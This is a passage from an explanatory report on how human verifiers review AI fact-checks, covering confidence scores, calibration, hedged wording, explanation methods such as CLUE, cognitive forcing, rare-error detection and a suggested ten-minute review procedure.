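Many AI tools attach a confidence score to the whole verdict, such as the 31% beside "False" in the windmill experiment. A verifier with a long queue might use these scores to decide which fact-checks to examine closely. How well that works depends on what the score measures and whether the verifier reads it correctly.

### Where a score comes from

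Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods for estimating an LLM's uncertainty into three groups:

- The system can use token probabilities. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, with the rest on other words, the score for "true" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.
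- The system can run the model repeatedly and measure how well the answers agree. The DeepMind assistant worked this way.
- The system can ask the model to state a percentage, which the model writes like any other text.

The confidence percentages that models state are often too high. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that they are also less accurate than scores taken from token probabilities. Developers may still have to use stated percentages when a company does not give access to its model's internal workings.

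None of these methods can account for evidence the AI never found. If the AI had found only copies of the windmill poster, all three methods could have given a "true" verdict a high score.

### What calibration tells a verifier

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI gives ten verdicts a score of 70% each. If seven are right, the scores are calibrated. The verifier knows to expect about three errors, but because the ten scores are identical, they don't show which verdicts are wrong.

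To measure calibration, researchers group verdicts with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. Suppose 60 verdicts have an average score of 90% but only 80% are right, and another 40 have an average score of 60% and 65% are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

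A score with low calibration error can still be useless for finding mistakes. For example, two AIs might each get 70 of 100 verdicts right. One gives every verdict a score of 70%. The other gives 50 verdicts a score of 90%, of which 45 are right, and 50 verdicts a score of 50%, of which 25 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A verifier with time to check 50 verdicts would reach about 15 of the first AI's 30 errors, because every verdict has the same score. Checking the second AI's 50 low-scored verdicts would reach 25 errors and miss five, all scored at 90%.

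Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "discrimination". A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AI that always gives 70% has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the other has an AUC of about 0.74.

### What 31% means for the windmill claim

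The way Warren and colleagues derived their certainty score suggests that "False" with 31% certainty did not mean the verdict was probably wrong. Participants could reasonably have read it that way, because the researchers told them that the score showed how confident the AI was that its verdict was correct.

They started from the probabilities that the model gave to its possible verdicts and calculated the entropy, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are:

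u = −Σ p × ln(p)

Entropy is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest when every verdict is equally likely. The paper's appendix gives the formula for entropy but not the one that converts it to a percentage. The 31% can hardly be the probability of "False", because the appendix lists three possible verdicts (true, false and not enough information), and the most probable of three must have a probability of at least 33.3%.

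A natural way to convert entropy into a confidence score is to divide it by its maximum and subtract the result from one. If the model chose only between true and false, as the main text of the paper implies, a score of 31% would mean a probability of about 82% that the claim is false. With the appendix's three verdicts, the probability of "False" could be anywhere from 49% to 74%, depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two. An even split between all the verdicts scores 0%, so the score can be low even when the model clearly favours one verdict.

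The score also doesn't show which verdict was second most likely. Probabilities of 70% for "false", 24% for "not enough information" and 6% for "true" give a score of about 31%, and the score is the same if the last two probabilities are swapped. In the first case a verifier might look for more evidence, and in the second for evidence that supports the claim. Displaying all three probabilities would show this difference and prevent the misreading.

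If the researchers used this conversion, the AI's wrong verdict on tea bags, which scored 73%, had a probability between 91% and 95%.

Participants seemed to respond to the score, accepting 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. The two groups contained different claims, which may account for some of the gap. Following the score could not have helped participants catch errors, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts in each group were wrong.

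### Doubt expressed in words

An AI can also express doubt with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question when different phrases introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". The rates for phrases in between were less predictable, at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, a developer cannot assume that readers will understand a phrase to express the intended degree of doubt.

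An early experiment found that such hedges helped. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the internet, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

| Display | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
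|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine percentage points, a statistically significant gain, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not significant. Because half the AI's answers were wrong, the table implies that participants caught roughly 33% of errors without hedges, 40% with impersonal hedges and 48% with first-person hedges. By the same calculation, hedges did not reduce accuracy when the AI was correct. These figures are rough because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

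The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges could not have helped by pointing to the errors. They seem to have worked as a general reminder to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others, but their accuracy was about the same on both (76% and 74%). People without AI did at least as well as any group with it, and they used their own searches for 93% of their answers.

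A reminder that appears too often may drive people away. Participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, and one complained that it was "very non-committal".

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. In their main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, all since superseded, and estimated the probability that each was right. They saw the model's explanation but not its confidence score. The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing, and they generally overestimated the answers' reliability.

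Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the AI's answers. The AUC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the AI wrote only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", though this difference was not statistically clear.

The researchers then used a simulation to test whether hedges would help if they matched the model's score. They had shown people "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions of the explanations regardless of the score, so they kept only the estimates where the wording fit, with "not sure" for low scores and "sure" for high ones. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

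However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They usually gave the AI's answer, and when they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. They had some sense of where the AI was weak but did not know the right answer. A verifier is in a better position because they can decline a doubtful verdict without knowing the correct one. Someone still has to find the correct verdict, though, and hedged wording helps with that no more than a confidence score does.

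### How CLUE explains a score

Professional fact-checkers have asked for a score that comes with its reason, for example that the scientist behind a key report has had papers retracted. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE that looks for reasons in the evidence. Warren and colleagues used it to write the explanations of certainty in the windmill experiment. With one claim and two documents, it works as follows:

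1. The system calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts.
2. It compares the claim with each document, and the documents with each other. For each comparison it uses the model's attention weights, which control how strongly the model connects one token with another when it processes text. An algorithm groups strongly connected tokens and joins neighbouring ones into short passages. The result is a list of paired passages, ranked by the strength of the connection.
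3. A second model, GPT-4o in the main tests, labels each pair "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".
4. The system puts the three top-ranked pairs and their labels into a prompt. The original model then gives its verdict and explains how each pair affects its certainty.

In a variant called steering, the system also reduces the model's attention to all other text while it writes the explanation. Both versions of CLUE need access to the model's internal workings, so an organisation cannot apply the whole method to a closed commercial model.

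The explanation for the windmill claim is one disappointing result. It treats the headline about Homer-Dixon as a contradiction. It also says that "expended to" in the evidence agrees with "invested in building" in the claim, and that this makes "False" less certain. The two phrases are about the same subject, but that is no reason to believe the claim. The explanation never mentions the difference between good and poor sites, which is the source of the doubt a verifier would need to resolve.

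Another claim in the experiment was that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. The AI judged it true with 35% certainty. Its explanation gives three reasons, all supposed to increase its certainty, so a reader cannot learn from them why the score is low.

Sun and colleagues tested whether CLUE's explanations are faithful to the model's uncertainty by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the claims and evidence. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the inserted words that change the model's entropy most. They measured this correlation on 600 cases from each of two datasets, with 12 insertions per case. For explanations from an ordinary prompt, it was between −0.03 and −0.13 across three models, so they tended to mention the words that changed the entropy less. CLUE with steering raised the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.10, but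 even 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

Errors in the early steps also reached the explanations. The researchers inspected 150 pairs of passages from health claims and found that 35 contained a fragment, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D", or wording too vague to interpret. GPT-4o had mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those appeared in explanations.

The human evaluation gives only limited support for CLUE's explanations. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each claim, one from the ordinary prompt and two from versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first in 73% of the rankings for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality, but random ranking would put one first about 67% of the time, since two of the three came from CLUE. The raters also agreed little with one another on most criteria. They judged the quality of the explanations and did not look for wrong verdicts.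 In the windmill experiment, where people had to decide whether to accept verdicts, CLUE's explanations brought no statistically clear improvement over the score alone.

### Scores for single steps and words

A display can show a score for each part of an answer instead of explaining one score. Villavicencio and colleagues tried this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants could open links and search the web.

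One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of arguments for and against the main claim, each with its own score. A fourth saw words highlighted in red, with darker shades for less probable words.

| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 48.3% |
| For the whole answer | 76.6% | 44.9% |
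| For each argument | 82.0% | 48.1% |
| For each word | 88.6% | 42.7% |

No display improved error detection, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Scores for single words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% without scores). A word's probability is a poor measure of whether a statement is true, because a model can split probability between two synonyms but assign a high probability to a false date. Readers who saw mostly pale text may have assumed that the answer was reliable.

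When people saw the argument diagram, they opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. People did about as well with less checking, which supports that reading. But a diagram built from the AI's own answer cannot reveal a source the AI missed, so a drop in outside searches is a bad sign for catching that kind of error.

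The displays differed in level of detail, graphic design and the source of their scores. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages stated by the model. The study therefore cannot show which of these differences mattered.

### Doubts a verifier can act on

A low confidence score may lead a verifier to check a verdict, but it does not show them where to begin, as a specific doubt can. The table compares four such doubts with a score alone.

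| What the AI reports | What the verifier can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources conflict | Find out whether they measured the same thing | One document gives the calories in an average scone, the other those in the largest scone in a survey |
| Information is missing | Search for it, or ask an expert | The windmill documents give no figure for the energy used to build a turbine |
| The claim has more than one reading | Choose a reading, or change the verdict to "misleading" | A windmill on a windless hilltop, or wind power in general |
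| A source is doubtful | Look for a better one | Both documents on tea bags come from companies that sell plastic-free ones |
| "31% certain" | Decide whether to check at all | The windmill verdict |

The scone claim shows how quickly a specific doubt can lead to an answer. The largest scone in the survey had about 756 calories, or 38% of a woman's recommended daily intake and 30% of a man's. The claim is about what a scone "can" equal, so the average scone does not refute it. The verifier only has to decide whether a claim that holds for women and just misses for men counts as true.

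CLUE covers only conflict and agreement within the evidence it receives. It cannot report that a document is missing, and it can report a scientist's retracted papers only if the evidence mentions them. Other software could supply some of these warnings. A search log can show that the AI found no primary source, and a database of retractions can show that an author has retracted papers. These checks do not depend on the model's confidence, so a tool could run them on every fact-check, including those with high scores, such as the one on tea bags.

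## The verifier's skill, time and working procedure

A specific doubt is useful only to a verifier with the knowledge and time to follow it up. This is one reason the same display can help one person but not another. In the Google DeepMind study, for example, seeing the evidence helped newcomers but gave people with more practice no clear advantage.

### Lay people and journalists

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. Each person rated the truthfulness of eight news items and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made two of its eight ratings wrong, choosing items that were clearly true or clearly fake so that participants had a fair chance of noticing the errors.

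One group saw only the AI's rating. Another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a written explanation. People wrote these explanations using sources such as the fact-checking site Snopes, so they may have been better than an AI's own.

With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's own 75%. Journalists' accuracy went from 88% to 89%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were already more accurate than the AI, so they had little to gain from it.

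Written explanations seemed to bring crowdworkers close to journalists in accuracy. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both groups saw highlights (p = 0.02), but not when both saw explanations (p = 0.32). However, only ten journalists saw the explanations, and a comparison that small can miss a substantial difference.

On the two items the AI got wrong, both journalists and crowdworkers became less accurate after seeing its rating, but journalists moved less towards the wrong ratings. Journalists who rated their own media literacy higher lost less accuracy than other journalists, though with 27 people this is only weak evidence.

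*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that people found the explanations useful and clear, but that the explanations did not consistently improve results. Median accuracy was higher in both groups with written explanations, but individual scores also varied more. The recruitment figures and several test statistics match those in the 2024 paper, so this appears to be a second analysis of the same experiment, not a replication.

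In the later paper, participants also described how they usually judge whether an article is reliable. About 69% of their answers mentioned the source's reputation, and only about 16% mentioned checking facts. This is another reason to show a passage before its publisher's name.

### When a check is worth the effort

A capable verifier may still decide that a check isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance often results from this kind of choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

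q × d × L > c

Here q is the probability that the AI is wrong, d is the probability that the check would reveal the error, L is the cost of approving a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check.

The researchers tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the route it gave went through a wall. The results mostly fit the account:

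- **Difficulty:** Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference on smaller ones, which people could solve more easily themselves.
- **Effort of checking:** Written directions such as "left, left, up" did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation.
- **Visibility of the error:** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw this display accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.
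- **Stakes:** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

An exact passage beside the AI's statement is easier to check than a link to a long report, much as a route drawn on a maze is easier to check than written directions. But neither the passage nor the link makes it easy to notice a source the AI missed.

Higher stakes don't always solve the problem either: in the DeepMind study, a bonus for accuracy did not prevent overreliance.

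The formula also suggests that people will check less as the AI improves. Suppose a check reveals 60% of errors. The expected benefit of checking is 0.12L if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but only 0.012L if it is wrong 2% of the time. The check would then have to take a tenth as much effort to be worth making. The maze studies did not test this prediction.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

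Designers can also stop people from approving an answer immediately, using measures that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the photos. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

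| Help | Right ingredient, all photos | Right ingredient, AI wrong | AI's wrong ingredient accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion and explanation, with forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing raised the error detection rate from 36% to 52%, but when the AI was wrong, people still found the right ingredient less often than those who had no AI. Accuracy over all the photos hardly changed. The published figures imply that people were right on about 67% of the photos the AI got right with forcing, and about 72% without forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a delay or a button.

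People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants who rated a design higher for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose a review tool, as the ratings collected by Palod and colleagues also suggest.

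The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking improved from 2% to 11% accuracy on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient.

Experiments with language models suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect people from its errors. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, people gave their own answer before consulting a single AI adviser, but a wrong adviser still misled many of them. Participants in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment also rated each item first. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so deciding first may still have helped.

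*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) examines forcing in AI-assisted writing and warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), the evidence for forcing comes from single decisions, not long conversations with an AI. The paper also cites a study in which people judged information better when the AI presented its assessment as a question instead of an explanation. For the tea bag claim, a tool might display the question, "Does evidence about some tea bags support a claim about all of them?"

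### Combining automatic and manual checks

People given several tools choose different ways to work. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against a dataset of 1,724 films. Participants could run an automatic check, question an AI chatbot, look through the data table or build their own charts.

Nine participants usually started with the AI and then confirmed its answer by hand. Six started by hand and used the AI as a supplement, and four did both at once. Many changed their approach from claim to claim. One stopped using the automatic check after it gave a wrong verdict.

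Participants often used charts to check the AI, opening the chart builder 55 times after an automatic check. But a manual check helps only verifiers who have the skill to use it. One participant found making charts "too much of a mental task" and relied on the AI tools instead.

The researchers had written six claims into the article and decided the correct verdict for each. The table compares their verdicts with those of the automatic check and the participants.

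| Correct verdict | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 56 of 79 (71%) | 60 of 79 (76%) |

Participants were very confident (6.35 out of 7 on average), but they recognised only about half of the misleading claims. Most of these mistakes were on one claim, that dramas have the highest average rating, so audiences universally prefer serious stories. A chart would confirm the rating, and a verifier could easily stop there without asking whether the conclusion follows.

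Some participants checked one AI tool against the other. Both tools used GPT-4.1, so they could easily make the same mistake. Agreement with a chart built directly from the data is better evidence, as long as the chart tests the whole claim.

The study can't show which working procedure catches the most errors, because participants chose their own and the researchers did not compare detection rates between procedures. All the participants had a university degree, and most were familiar with charts and AI, so other verifiers might find the manual tools harder to use.

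### When errors are rare

In the main fact-checking experiments, the AI was wrong between about a fifth and half of the time. Errors may be much rarer in a deployed system, and research on other tasks suggests that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51% of those cells. They missed fewer when cancerous cells were more common, but also raised more false alarms. Experience may not remove the problem. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a study of newly trained airport screeners by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "trained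 observers miss rare targets, too".

Asking more people to vote does not necessarily help. If each of three people independently notices an error with probability p, the probability that a majority notices it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When each verifier notices fewer than half of the errors, a majority vote of three catches fewer than one verifier alone. If each person independently notices 40% of errors, a majority of three notices only 35%. If one objection is enough to stop a fact-check, the three together catch 78%, but they also stop more correct verdicts. Majority voting worked well in the DeepMind study because most individual judgements were right.

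Another approach is to insert cases with known answers. Airport security uses software called threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. These tests measure the screener's performance and make targets less rare.

Epping and colleagues tested a similar method with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. People received feedback and competed for prizes only on the third of the images that had known answers. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the known images had the same proportion, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half the known images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

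Catching more errors at the expense of rejecting more correct verdicts is less worthwhile when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 fact-checks are wrong, raising the detection rate by 20 percentage points catches four more errors, while rejecting an extra 5% of the correct verdicts sends 49 of them back for further work.

Inserted errors would also make it much easier to measure a verifier's detection rate. Someone who reviews 50 fact-checks a week from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time meets about one real error a week, so it would take about two years to meet 100. Inserting one error each working day would give 100 in 20 weeks, enough to estimate a detection rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. The estimate would be too high if the inserted errors were easier to spot than real ones. Errors that an organisation found after publication would make better tests than invented ones,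 as long as verifiers did not recognise them. The software would have to remove every test item before publication.

If a visible failure makes verifiers more alert, the effect may fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When a correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. A simple test of this difference gives p ≈ 0.03, but the samples are small. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, so a verifier's sense of having checked carefully is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

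Researchers do not appear to have tested inserting errors into AI fact-checks, or measured how error detection changes when the AI is wrong only 2% or 5% of the time. The results from medical images may not carry over, because a person looking at a cell has only the image, while a verifier can read a source or search for another. But a verifier who expects the AI to be right may not do either.

### Reviewing one claim in ten minutes

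The table sets out a way to review one AI fact-check in ten minutes, with the support for each step. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the times are suggestions. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took about two and a half minutes per claim when using the Wikipedia passages, so ten minutes should leave room for a short search.

| Minutes | Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
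| 0–1 | With the AI's verdict hidden, read the claim in context and note what would make it false | Partial: deciding first was one of three forcing designs that together reduced overreliance on a task about meals |
| 1–4 | Open the passages the AI selected, read the text around them and reach a provisional verdict | Good for new verifiers: evidence alone avoided the harm done by the AI's reasoning and verdict; the benefit for practised people is unclear |
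| 4–5 | Reveal the AI's verdict and explanation, and compare each statement with its passage | Indirect: people who opened links accepted fewer wrong answers, but they may have been more careful to begin with |
| 5–9 | Check who produced the sources and when, read the search log, and search independently if necessary | None for this step: it rests on newsroom practice and studies of AI errors |
| 9–10 | Approve, correct or escalate | Partial: several people's votes beat individual judgements in the DeepMind study, but nobody has tested rules for escalation |

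For example, when checking the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, the verifier notes in the first minute that the claim has two parts, "all" and "harmful", and that a single plastic-free tea bag would refute the first. They then open the AI's two documents, one of which rules out "all", and reach a provisional verdict of "false". When they reveal the AI's verdict of "true", they already have a reason to reject it.

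Both documents come from sellers of plastic-free tea bags, so before publishing "false", the verifier should use the remaining minutes to look for an independent source, such as a laboratory study that found bags without plastic. An expert would need to judge whether microplastics from tea are harmful, but the claim about all tea bags is false either way.

An independent search matters most when the evidence seems to support the AI. Even people who opened a link in the experiment by Kim and colleagues accepted most of the AI's wrong answers, so reading its sources is not always enough. The verifier should search in different words if:

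- the AI searched only for the claim's own wording;
- all its sources repeat one original, or have an interest in the answer;
- a primary source should exist but the AI did not find it;
- the AI answered "not enough information" and its passages do not settle the claim.

The verifier should pass the fact-check to a colleague or expert if the answer depends on specialist knowledge or unpublished data, if two reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, or if a mistake could cause serious harm. They should also do this if time runs out before they can point to the passage that settles the claim. The tool should not record a claim as approved just because the ten minutes have ended. The colleague should see the claim and the evidence before the first verifier's conclusion, because another person's verdict could influence them much as the AI's can.

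Few organisations could give every fact-check ten minutes, since 1,000 fact-checks would take about 167 hours. Organisations could instead reserve the full procedure for potentially harmful claims, fact-checks with a specific warning, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors that the AI makes confidently and that no warning picks up. It also shows roughly how often the AI is wrong, though a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If verifiers check 100 randomly chosen fact-checks and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, even if the verifiers missed none.
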